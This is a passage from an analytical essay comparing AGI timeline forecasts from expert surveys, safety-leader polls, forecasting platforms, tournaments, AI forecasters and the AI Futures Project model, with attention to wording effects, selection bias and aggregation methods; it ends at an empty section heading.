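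A response rate of 15% is normal for a survey this size, but the people who answered might still differ from those who didn't. AI Impacts' invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", which made it harder for people to choose whether to take part based on their opinions. The team looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. People in Asia were somewhat less likely than average to respond, and respondents who had studied there expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than other respondents did. A representative sample might therefore have given a slightly earlier date.

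Only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when such machines would arrive, so enthusiasts and worriers are unlikely to have dominated the results. The low figure also means that most of the 2,778 respondents gave a quick opinion on something they hadn't studied.

### Two wording effects

AI Impacts tested how much the wording matters by randomly giving respondents different versions of the question. Some had to say when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. Within each group, half named the year in which the chance would reach a given level, and the other half gave the chance for a given year. Because the assignment was random, large differences between the groups must come from the questions. These are the median answers:

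| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| How many years until the chance is 10%? | 5 | 40 |
| How many years until the chance is 50%? | 20 | 70 |
| How many years until the chance is 90%? | 50 | 100 |
| What is the chance within 10 years? | 10% | 0% |
| What is the chance within 20 years? | 30% | 2% |
| What is the chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations)? | 50% | 10% |

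People who had to name a year for every task put the chance at 50% within 20 years. People who had to give a probability put it at only 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. The fitted curves reach 50% after 17 years (2040) in the first version and 34 years (2057) in the second.

The difference between tasks and occupations is far larger. The averaged curve for occupations reached 50% in 2116, 69 years after the one for tasks. Yet an occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation too, and the date for occupations should be about the same or earlier.

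Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for the occupations question than for the tasks question. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Before the occupations question, respondents also had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, the category that includes their own. Thinking of a particular job that is hard to automate may have made full automation seem further away.

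Both effects are larger than the 13-year change between 2022 and 2023. But the wording stayed the same between rounds, so the survey is more useful for tracking changes of opinion than for estimating a date. Even the 34 years from the more cautious version is less than the 37 years from both versions combined in 2022.

Small samples can't reliably detect such changes, even when the same people answer twice. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a report on a 2019 survey, includes 49 researchers who had also answered in 2016. Their combined median was 2062 in the first survey and 2076 in the second. The question had two versions, and there was a statistically significant change among people who gave probabilities (*p* = 0.03) but not among those who named years (*p* = 0.86).

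Survey organisers can also misreport what they asked. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what percentage of panellists would eventually describe progress up to 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid, but it reported the answers as the probabilities of those outcomes. Someone who is sure that progress will be moderate may still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out the error, and the institute later corrected its report.

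### One date from two questions

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 survey, giving equal weight to the answers about tasks and the answers about occupations when combining them.

| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
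| Both together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method for occupations gives 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

He combined them because readers will remember one number whatever the authors do, and so far most have chosen the earlier one. He checked twenty papers that cited the survey. Of the seven that gave a date for full automation, six gave only the date for tasks. Epoch's review of timelines also used only the tasks figure from the 2022 round.

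Adamczewski also replaced the average probability for each year with the median. If three people give 5%, 10% and 90%, the average is 35% and the median is 10%. This change makes the combined curve steeper, which is why its 80% date is earlier than the one for tasks alone. He has "very low" confidence that the change is an improvement, and made it mainly because taking the median of the probabilities gives the same curve as taking the median of the years. For some years, few respondents gave a probability near either the average or the median. For example, one large group puts the probability that machines will be able to do every occupation by 2080 close to 0%, and another puts it close to 100%.

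His most useful change, and the one he is surest about, shows how much the respondents disagree. The middle half of their estimates of the chance of full automation ranged from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that people who are certain of full automation by 2103 don't seem like experts.

The 2073 date is a compromise between two sets of answers that can't both be right, so it shouldn't simply replace 2047. If one question misled people, averaging the two only halves the error. Answers from the same 2,778 people can produce a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2116, depending on choices that have nothing to do with AI. Adamczewski recommends quoting the 20% and 80% dates instead of the median. He also acknowledges that purists might call expert opinion on the question undefined or unstable.

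### The survey before the 2026 Summit

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for people who lead work on risks to humanity's survival. Before the 2026 meeting, the organisers surveyed attendees, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The survey defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. A role counted as automatable if machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone used the machines.

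The median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. For a 25% chance, the median of 48 answers was 2030. Some respondents said they would have given earlier dates if the definition had left out physical work. One put the difference at one to three years and expected robots to be the limiting factor.

The 14-year gap between this median and the researchers' 2047 is a poor measure of how far the two groups disagree. The surveys were 28 months apart, and the researchers' median had moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months before their survey. Another change of that size would nearly close the gap. The Summit question also asked about automating 90% of roles, which is easier than automating every task. However, because it is about jobs, its wording closely resembles AI Impacts' question about occupations,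 for which the median was 2116, 83 years later than the Summit median.

The narrow range of 2031 to 2036 measures how much the respondents' medians differ, not how sure each respondent is. If all 59 had given a median of 2033, the range would have had no width, even if each of them thought AGI could easily take until 2060.

The 25% dates give a rough idea of one person's uncertainty. Suppose a respondent's answers match the two medians, so that she gives a 25% chance by 2030 and 50% by 2033, four and seven years after the survey. If the logarithm of her waiting time follows a bell curve, the wait for a 75% chance is longer than the wait for 50% by the same factor of 7/4, or about 12 years, which gives 2038. Her middle 50% interval is then 2030 to 2038, and her 80% interval is about 2028 to 2046. She gives only about a one-in-three chance to AGI arriving between 2031 and 2036. Anyone who plans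 only for those years because "safety leaders agree" is ignoring outcomes that a typical safety leader gives about a two-thirds chance.

One commenter on the results made this mistake in reverse. He argued that the survey understated the uncertainty, because Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195. Another commenter pointed out that this compared one person's beliefs with many people's medians. The first commenter agreed and offered a better comparison with AI Impacts' 2023 survey, where the middle half of respondents' 50% dates ran from about 2045 to after 2120, a far wider spread than among the Summit's attendees.

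### How a field can come to agree without learning anything

A selection effect could explain much of this agreement. Suppose half of a population of 1,000 expects AGI soon and half expects it late. People who expect it soon have more reason to work on AI safety, so 10% of them join the field, compared with 2% of the others. The field then has 50 people who expect AGI soon and 10 who expect it late, so 83% of its members are in the early group. Nobody changed their mind or reasoned badly. In terms of odds,

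$$\frac{\text{early}}{\text{late}}\text{ in the field}=\frac{\text{early}}{\text{late}}\text{ in the population}\times\frac{\text{joining rate of the early group}}{\text{joining rate of the late group}}=1\times\frac{0.10}{0.02}=5$$

Each further stage of selection multiplies the odds. If organisers are twice as likely to invite a member of the early group to a meeting as someone outside it, the odds rise to 10 to 1, so 91% of those invited expect AGI soon.

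The calculation also works backwards, from the Summit respondents to the population they came from. Of the respondents, 73% gave a 50% date no later than 2035, which is odds of 2.7 to 1. Nobody has measured how likely people with such early dates were to end up at the Summit, relative to others. If they were five times as likely, only 35% of the population would have such early dates, and if they were twice as likely, 57% would.

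Some evidence suggests that the two groups differ in the expected direction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI. They rated the statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 1.9 among safety researchers, 2.9 in industry and 3.2 among academics. But only about ten of the 111 were safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship programme, and they may have formed their views after joining the field.

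AI researchers are also a selected group, because someone who thinks AI will never amount to much is likely to choose another subject. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys like AI Impacts' may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. The bias is probably in the same direction as at the Summit but weaker, because people go into machine learning for many reasons that don't depend on when AGI arrives.

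### The dispute over the Summit results

One critic described the survey as a kind of echo chamber. The critic said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, told them to read memos by some of the most central people in that group, polled them, and then presented the result as agreement among "leaders and key thinkers". The critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk.

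An organiser accepted part of this. The event was about existential risk, so it drew people who worry about it, and some had answered the survey after seeing the memos and the agenda. But the organisers had recommended particular memos only at the start and soon began ranking them by attendees' votes, and some of the recommended memos got few votes. The organiser thought that many attendees had probably filled in the survey before reading any memos, but did not have the full data to confirm this. The organiser also thought the results showed a wide range of views.

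The complaint about the reading list was mainly about priorities rather than timelines. The memos argued for more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power, and 73% of respondents wanted more resources for that. A few memos could easily change someone's priorities in a week, but they are less likely to have changed timeline estimates that most attendees had been discussing for years. For timelines, who was invited matters more. Another commenter pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders, and that people who work on AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and wouldn't come to such an event.

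Others argued about who was missing. One commenter listed five groups with distinct views, including academic machine learning researchers, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five had been decently represented. The first commenter suggested that a better test was whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics of the consensus from each group. That test suits timelines well, because the other attendees would learn more from a few well-informed people who expect AGI in 2060 than from another dozen who expect it in 2033.

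### Whether the specialists simply know more

People in a field may agree because of selection, but also because they have studied the evidence. People who doubted the accepted age of the Earth were presumably less likely to become geologists, but geologists' agreement about it is still good evidence because they have examined the rocks. Similarly, people who work on AI safety may give early dates because they have spent more time on the question than a researcher who considers it for a few minutes during a 16-minute survey.

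Grace and colleagues concede much of this. Their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and specialists in other subjects have often forecast badly. Grace and colleagues also treat the wording effects as evidence against the accuracy of the answers. If a change in wording that shouldn't matter moves the date by decades, the respondents probably had no firm estimate to report.

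Recent short-term forecasts also count in the specialists' favour, at least a little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. AI experts did better than superforecasters but still expected too little progress, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. The median expert on one panel expected AI to reach 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, a model scored 33% on one set of the problems, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Safety leaders who gave early dates look better after a period like this, but so would anyone who always expects fast progress, whether or not they understand it.

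Knowing more about AI safety is also different from knowing more about when powerful AI will arrive. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Safety researchers knew such concepts much better than the others, but knew slightly less about the technical side of machine learning. Instrumental convergence is a reason to worry about powerful AI whenever it arrives, so knowing about it doesn't help anyone predict the year.

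The same puzzle appears in the AI Impacts data on the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI. Among respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, 71% put that chance above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about them. Thinking about the subject may have improved respondents' forecasts, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to think about it. Grace and colleagues say they can't tell which.

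Agreement within AI safety that AGI is near is informative only if fewer people in the field would agree were AGI far away. If people joined because they already expected AGI soon and never revised their estimates, 83% of the field would expect it soon whether or not it was near, and the percentage would be no evidence about timelines. The agreement would be good evidence if many had joined expecting AGI later and shortened their estimates after studying the question.

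### What each survey is good for, and how to improve it

The AI Impacts survey is good evidence of what published AI researchers would say in October 2023 if asked without warning, and of how their opinions had changed. It refutes the claim that people who build AI dismiss the possibility of AGI within decades. It is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, and AI Impacts says its forecasts should be treated as rough estimates. But most respondents are outside effective altruism, so they probably share fewer errors with the people forum users follow. The survey could therefore be worth consulting, despite its low accuracy, for someone who already relies on Cotra and Kokotajlo.

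The Summit survey is useful for coordination because it shows when many people with influence over AI safety, as of February 2026, expected AGI to arrive. A grantmaker who learns that nearly three quarters of respondents have a median of 2035 or earlier might look for neglected projects that would be useful only if AGI comes later. The 59 answers are much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive than 59 independent estimates would be, because the attendees talk to one another and read one another's work.

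Random sampling would help most if the organisers also worked harder to get replies. Suppose 15% of those invited respond, and half of them expect AGI before some date. The share of everyone invited who expect this could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%, because nobody knows what the other 85% think. With a 60% response rate, the range would be 30% to 70%. AI Impacts says it spent about $100,000 on paying respondents, which would be enough to pay 500 people $200 each. A random sample of that size with a high response rate would probably be more informative than 2,778 volunteers. An even better design would ask random samples of AI researchers and of staff at safety organisations the same question in the same month. Any gap between the two groups' answers would then come from differences between the people, not from the date or the definition.

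The Summit's organisers could settle the argument about the memos by sending out the questionnaire before attendees read anything. They could then ask the same questions again at the end of the meeting. The first answers would be closer to independent impressions, and the changes would show how much the attendees had influenced each other. Field had people rate the same statements before and after reading a randomly chosen passage, and this method would also work for dates.

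Surveys could best separate knowledge from selection by asking respondents what evidence they rely on, whom they defer to, and what date they would have given before they joined the field. If most safety leaders already expected AGI soon when they joined, selection explains much of their agreement. If they changed their minds later, readers could check their reasons. Giving each person both versions of a question and letting them resolve any contradiction would also help. AI Impacts gave each person only one version to avoid confusion, but someone who sees that she has given both 20 and 40 years for the same event might work out which one she believes.

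## Estimates from forecasting platforms, teams and tournaments

The AI researchers and safety leaders in these surveys know a lot about AI, but few have a record as forecasters. Forecasting platforms, teams and tournaments look for people who have one, and score their answers once the outcome is known. Nobody has a score for AGI yet, so relying on these forecasters' AGI dates means assuming that people who are good at predicting next year's elections can also make useful forecasts about the 2040s.

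### How Metaculus produces a date

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and each question comes with rules for deciding when the event has happened. *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Barnett, 2020) requires a single system to reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose it as a machine. (Manifold, another forecasting site, copied these rules for its own version.) The same system must also assemble a model car from a kit, answer exam questions in dozens of subjects and solve programming problems like those in job interviews.

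Each forecaster enters a probability curve over dates. The site keeps everyone's latest curve and numbers the forecasters from the one who updated longest ago (*n* = 1) to the one who updated most recently. It then averages the curves with weights

$$w_n\propto e^{\sqrt{n}}$$

The date at the top of the page is the median of the averaged curve. Recent forecasts get more weight in that average than most readers probably realise. With 1,800 forecasters, the latest 57 forecasts have half the total weight, and the latest 200 have 92%.

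Metaculus scores people by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, compared with other forecasters. Someone whose probability curve is twice as high at the true date as the others' typical curve gets 100 × ln 2, or about 69 points. Under this rule, people expect to do best by reporting what they believe. But nobody gets points on Barnett's question until such a system arrives or the question closes in December 2199, so someone who entered a date in 2021 and never updated it hasn't lost any points yet.

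### From fifty years to five, and back up to six and a half

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes how the AGI forecast fell over four years, from about 50 years away to about five. The forecast stopped falling in 2025.

| Date of forecast | Median | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | 50 |
| May 2022 | 2040 | 18 |
| January 2023 | 2039 | 16 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5 |
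| October 2025 | October 2033 | 8 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 |

The March figure comes from a copy of the page that Longterm Wiki saved on the 15th. Another copy from that spring gives a median of August 2032. Small movements like this mean little. The median also moved from October 2033 to June 2033 during October 2025.

Even the three-and-a-half-year delay in the Metaculus median during 2025 may not mean that anyone changed their mind. Metaculus counted 1,499 forecasters in February 2025 and about 1,800 in October. If the 300 newcomers had forecast last and nobody else had updated, they would have had 98% of the weight. Some of the earlier forecasters surely did update, but the published median doesn't show how much of the shift came from them and how much from newcomers. The same problem came up in spring 2022, when one of the site's AGI dates suddenly moved several years earlier.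 A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that 60 people had joined in a few days, about a 20% increase, after a burst of alarmed posts about new AI papers. Under the current formula, the latest 60 of 360 forecasters would have 83% of the weight.

The wording of the question matters about as much. Metaculus also has an easier question, which Anthony (2020) posted, about a "weakly general" system. In October 2025 its median was August 2027, six years before the median for Barnett's question on the same day. The system must solve the maths part of an American college entrance exam from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, but the question doesn't involve model cars, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The question's median was 2050 in early 2020, and later fell from October 2042 to January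 2026 in about a year. By spring 2026 it was April 2028. AI was improving quickly at most other things, so the later date isn't a sign that AI had slowed down. Nobody has much commercial reason to build one system that passes all these tests.

### Samotsvety and the choice of good forecasters

One could instead ask only people with excellent records. In September 2022 Samotsvety, the small team whose forecast Epoch's staff had trusted most, gave a combined estimate of a 32% chance of AGI within twenty years. Beckstead gave 20% for almost the same period that month. By January 2023 the team's median was 2043, and it gave a 28% chance by 2030. If both forecasts were about the same event, the team's estimate was not very resilient, since the chance for the early 2040s rose from about a third to a half in four months, during which ChatGPT came out.

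Most of the evidence that Samotsvety forecasts well comes from its own website. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander uses a scale on which GPT-4 scores 0, professional superforecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster about 100. Samotsvety's published statistics suggest a score of 50. Alexander calls the page "something of an advertisement", because the team could choose which numbers to report. A reviewer thought 40 was more realistic, which would still be better than the professionals.

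Sempere (2023), a member of Samotsvety, notes in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that the team expects relatively large changes from AI, while the forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute picked for its study of existential risk expected much smaller ones. Both groups did well on short-term questions. A funder who wants to ask the best forecasters therefore still has to decide which ones, and that choice may change the estimate by decades. Samotsvety also overlaps with other sources in this field, since Lifland, whose AGI dates the AI Futures Project publishes, was a member.

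### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Institute's study ran for four months in 2022 to test whether such groups could persuade each other. Its 169 participants were roughly half superforecasters and half specialists in AI, nuclear war, climate change or pandemics. They first forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only specialists, then in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's arguments. Hadshar explains that the study rewarded participants for giving persuasive reasons as well as for accuracy.

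One question asked whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100, so their median was in the late 2070s if the chance rises steadily after 2050. AI specialists gave 9% by 2030. The groups were also far apart on risk:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
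| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

After months of argument, with money at stake, the two groups disagreed about AI roughly as much as they had at the start. One participant later wrote that neither group seemed to know much about AI that he didn't already know. He suspected that most of the changes of opinion were "the blind leading the blind", and was more impressed that leading AI researchers had since changed their minds.

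The tournament also asked about nearer dates, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
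| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did worse. Dividing the specialists' probability for each outcome by the superforecasters' shows how strongly that outcome favours the specialists. Multiplying the four ratios gives 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour, but this assumes the outcomes are independent. A single cause, such as language models improving faster than anyone expected, could explain all four. If the four outcomes count as only one piece of evidence, the typical ratio of about 2.8 to 1 is a fairer measure. These results are a reason to trust the specialists more about AI, but perhaps not much more.

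The forecasters also misjudged what drives AI progress. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the superforecasters' range for algorithmic progress as gains of 1.2 to 1.6 times a year, and the experts' as 1.4 to 1.7 times. Epoch's range was 1.6 to 4.5 times. Both groups expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by less than 20% a year, while Epoch's range started at 34%. These low estimates are partly why Cotra's model gave a date of about 2090 with the superforecasters' inputs.

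### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Institute then set up a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public to answer new questions regularly over three years (Forecasting Research Institute, *Introducing LEAP*). Most of the superforecasters qualified through an earlier geopolitical tournament, and a few through a public forecasting site, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, nearly three times as long as AI Impacts asked its respondents to spend.

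In April and May 2026 the panel first forecast when AGI would arrive. AGI here means a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and it counts as achieved once more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047 if it happens.

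These conditional medians are easy to misread as ordinary medians. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and half of that 80% falls before 2050, the chance by 2050 is only 40%. The experts' conditional 75% date was 2065, which gives a 60% chance by then. Their unconditional median is therefore around 2057, though this is approximate because it combines medians from different people's answers. This estimate is 24 years later than the Summit attendees' median, even though the attendees' definition also included physical work.

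The superforecasters' estimates had changed the most since 2022. The tournament's superforecasters gave AGI a 21% chance of arriving by 2050, and the panel's gave it about 40% by 2047. Different definitions and different people may explain some of this change, but the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the panel's surveys in both 2025 and 2026 also raised their average ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040. On a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups.

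Todd, who sits on the panel, compared several of its forecasts with what happened:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Below 32% for most panellists | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI by the end of 2025 | 4% for most panellists | 5.7% |

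Even forecasts a few months ahead were too cautious. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts in the spring 2026 survey expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The forecasters were right, however, that AI has so far had no large effect on GDP or employment. The panel may therefore be more reliable for people whose plans depend on economic disruption than for those whose plans depend on AI capabilities.

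The panel's pooled distributions are wide. About half of their variance comes from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If all the experts agreed on a central date, the standard deviation would shrink by only about 30%, because it is the square root of the variance.

### Does a good short-term record carry over?

The tournament's data offer the most direct test so far of whether skill at short-term questions carries over to long-term ones. The Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero. If skill at short-term questions made people more accurate about this century's risks, the best forecasters should agree more with each other than with the worst, and there is no sign yet that they do.

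The scores may not measure much skill in any case. Superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate across all subjects, and both did far better than the public. But the typical participant was no more accurate than a rule that predicts no change, or one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant's, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend. Extending the trend would have worked well for AI, and a commenter on the tournament argued that projecting computing budgets and known scaling laws forward was a better starting point than anything its participants produced.

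Sempere explains why a track record can favour the wrong forecaster. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, a forecaster who says 0% will score slightly better than one who says 2%. The chance that it doesn't happen in ten years is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, so the forecaster who says 0% will usually have the better ten-year record. Superforecasters developed their skills on political questions where things mostly stay the same. Expecting little change works well on those questions but could mislead them about a technology that changes every few months.

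Studies of long-range forecasts are rare because researchers must wait so long for results. In 2023 Philip Tetlock, who led the research that identified superforecasters, and his colleagues published one on forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on topics where specialists had no advantage at short range. Specialist knowledge can therefore help over decades in some fields, and short-range results give some indication of which. However, nuclear programmes and borders change slowly, so the study provides little evidence about AI forecasts.

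The best case for trusting a short track record comes from people who forecast AI itself. Epoch AI surveyed forecasters, typically junior AI professionals, about 2025, and their median forecast was roughly right on most benchmarks related to AI research. Half of them expected AI to match humans at every task by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Their accuracy is slight evidence for those dates. But they could be right about next year's benchmarks and wrong about how much real work an AI with a high score can do, and much of the disagreement about AGI is about the second question.

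Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI an anomaly because forecasting methods that work elsewhere seem to fail there. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one in September. Alexander adds that some experts see no anomaly. They have a point, since a single burst of progress can make dozens of forecasts wrong at once. A reader could correct for superforecasters' past errors by moving all their capability dates earlier, but how much earlier depends on whether the recent pace will last, which can't be determined from their record.

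### A number without reasons

*The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that platforms mostly produce probabilities without the reasoning that would make them useful. For example, a reader who learns that the Metaculus median has moved from 2030 to 2033 can't tell whether chips became more expensive, benchmarks stalled, or 300 new forecasters joined. She can't find and replace a mistaken input in a median of 1,800 forecasts, the way readers did with Cotra's model. She also can't tell whether the forecasters have already used her own evidence, so she risks double counting it.

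Defenders of forecasting can answer that people often act sensibly on numbers they can't explain, such as when they pack an umbrella because of a 70% chance of rain. They can rely on that number without understanding the weather model because weather forecasters have been well calibrated over thousands of days. AGI forecasters don't have a long record that could take the place of an explanation.

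A more practical reply is to collect the forecasters' reasons along with their numbers. Members of the Institute's panel wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation in the first three surveys, so a funder would need someone to find the few claims on which they differ. *The near-term potential of AI forecasting* argues that reasons must be good enough to persuade people strongly committed to the opposite view, and that AI can now help to write them. But the tournament's participants had both reasons and incentives, and they still didn't agree. Even so, reasons that fail to persuade can show a reader what to investigate next.

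### AI systems as forecasters

In October 2025, Metaculus users' median date for an AI that would beat humans at Metaculus forecasting was January 2031. This was probably too cautious as well. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in mid-2025 a team of the best bots trailed professionals by 20 points, meaning that the bots typically gave about 18% less probability than the professionals to what happened. By the spring of 2026, the professionals' lead over 297 questions was small enough to be due to chance, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026). De Neufville, who had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that in August bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first.

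The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced a similar result in July. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the humans in that comparison had last forecast in 2024, while the models had kept improving. The Institute had acknowledged this and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn. The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots answer the same questions at the same time.

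The main attraction of AI forecasts for someone who needs a timeline estimate is their low price. Alexander paid $8 for a forecast about the common cold that took five minutes and came with reasons and 212 sources. At that price, a grantmaker could ask for an AGI date, remove one piece of evidence, and ask again. If removing the revenue figures moved the median by five years, she would know to check those figures. She could also ask how the date would change if governments restricted large training runs, which no crowd has time to work out for every policy. However, when the Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they were much worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones. They have also underestimated AI progress, as human forecasters tend to, so an AGI date from one of them may be wrong in the same direction as the superforecasters'.

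AI systems' errors are unlikely to be independent of human ones. On many ForecastBench questions, the systems receive the current prediction market price, and Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked whether forecasters improved on it. Of 527 forecasters, human and AI, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none clearly beat it after correction for the number of tests. A system could therefore look as good as a superforecaster mainly by staying close to the crowd's forecast.

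Suppose a system gives equal weight to the Metaculus median and its own analysis. A reader who averages its answer with Metaculus, thinking she has two separate sources, gives the crowd three quarters of the weight. If the crowd's errors and those of the system's own analysis are independent and equally large, her average is worth 1.6 independent sources instead of two. Several systems built on the same language model would add even less. When Alexander asked two companies' systems about the common cold, they gave 7% and 8.8%. The answers could be close because both are accurate, or because the systems had similar training and used the same web pages.

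A developer could test for this by running a system with and without access to human forecasts and comparing its AGI dates. The test would reveal only part of the dependence, because the underlying model was probably trained on *AI 2027*, Cotra's report and years of forum arguments. A model trained without that text could add more information, even if it were somewhat less accurate.

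## Estimates revised as evidence arrives: the AI Futures Project

A handful of people at the AI Futures Project publish the reasoning behind their forecasts, which readers can't see in the Metaculus median of about 1,800 people's forecasts. Since April 2025 they have released their model, the values they enter into it and their corrections to its output, and they have revised all three several times. When one of their forecast dates changes, readers can usually find out whether someone changed the model, entered a new value or stopped believing the result.

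### The forecast behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described AI companies automating their own programming and then building superintelligence during 2027. They chose 2027 because it was their most likely single year. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, and his co-authors' medians were later still, so *Introducing AI 2027* told readers to think of the scenario as "80th percentile fast".

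The model published with the scenario forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any programming task the best engineer at an AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. Its simpler method extended the trend in METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks it completes half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the same measure for tasks it completes 80% of the time. In August 2025, Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025.

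To get a date from this trend, a forecaster must decide what horizon a superhuman coder needs and whether the doublings will speed up. Suppose the horizon is now one hour, the coder needs 2,000 hours (about a working year), and the next doubling will take six months. If every doubling takes six months, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in 5.5 years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it gets there in 3.4 years, and the horizon becomes infinite after 6/0.1 = 60 months, whatever its length today. Starting from one minute would add three years to the constant-doubling estimate but only about nine months to the accelerating one. The assumed shape of the curve can therefore matter more than METR's measurements.

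The team gave the two shapes equal weight. In a discussion under *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, one of the model's authors said they had included the accelerating curve mainly for conceptual reasons and that the data so far didn't distinguish much between the two.

Two variants of the model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, but Lifland chose 2030 because the model might be flawed or incomplete and other ways of looking at the question suggested later dates. He then added a year to get his AGI median of 2031.

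### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

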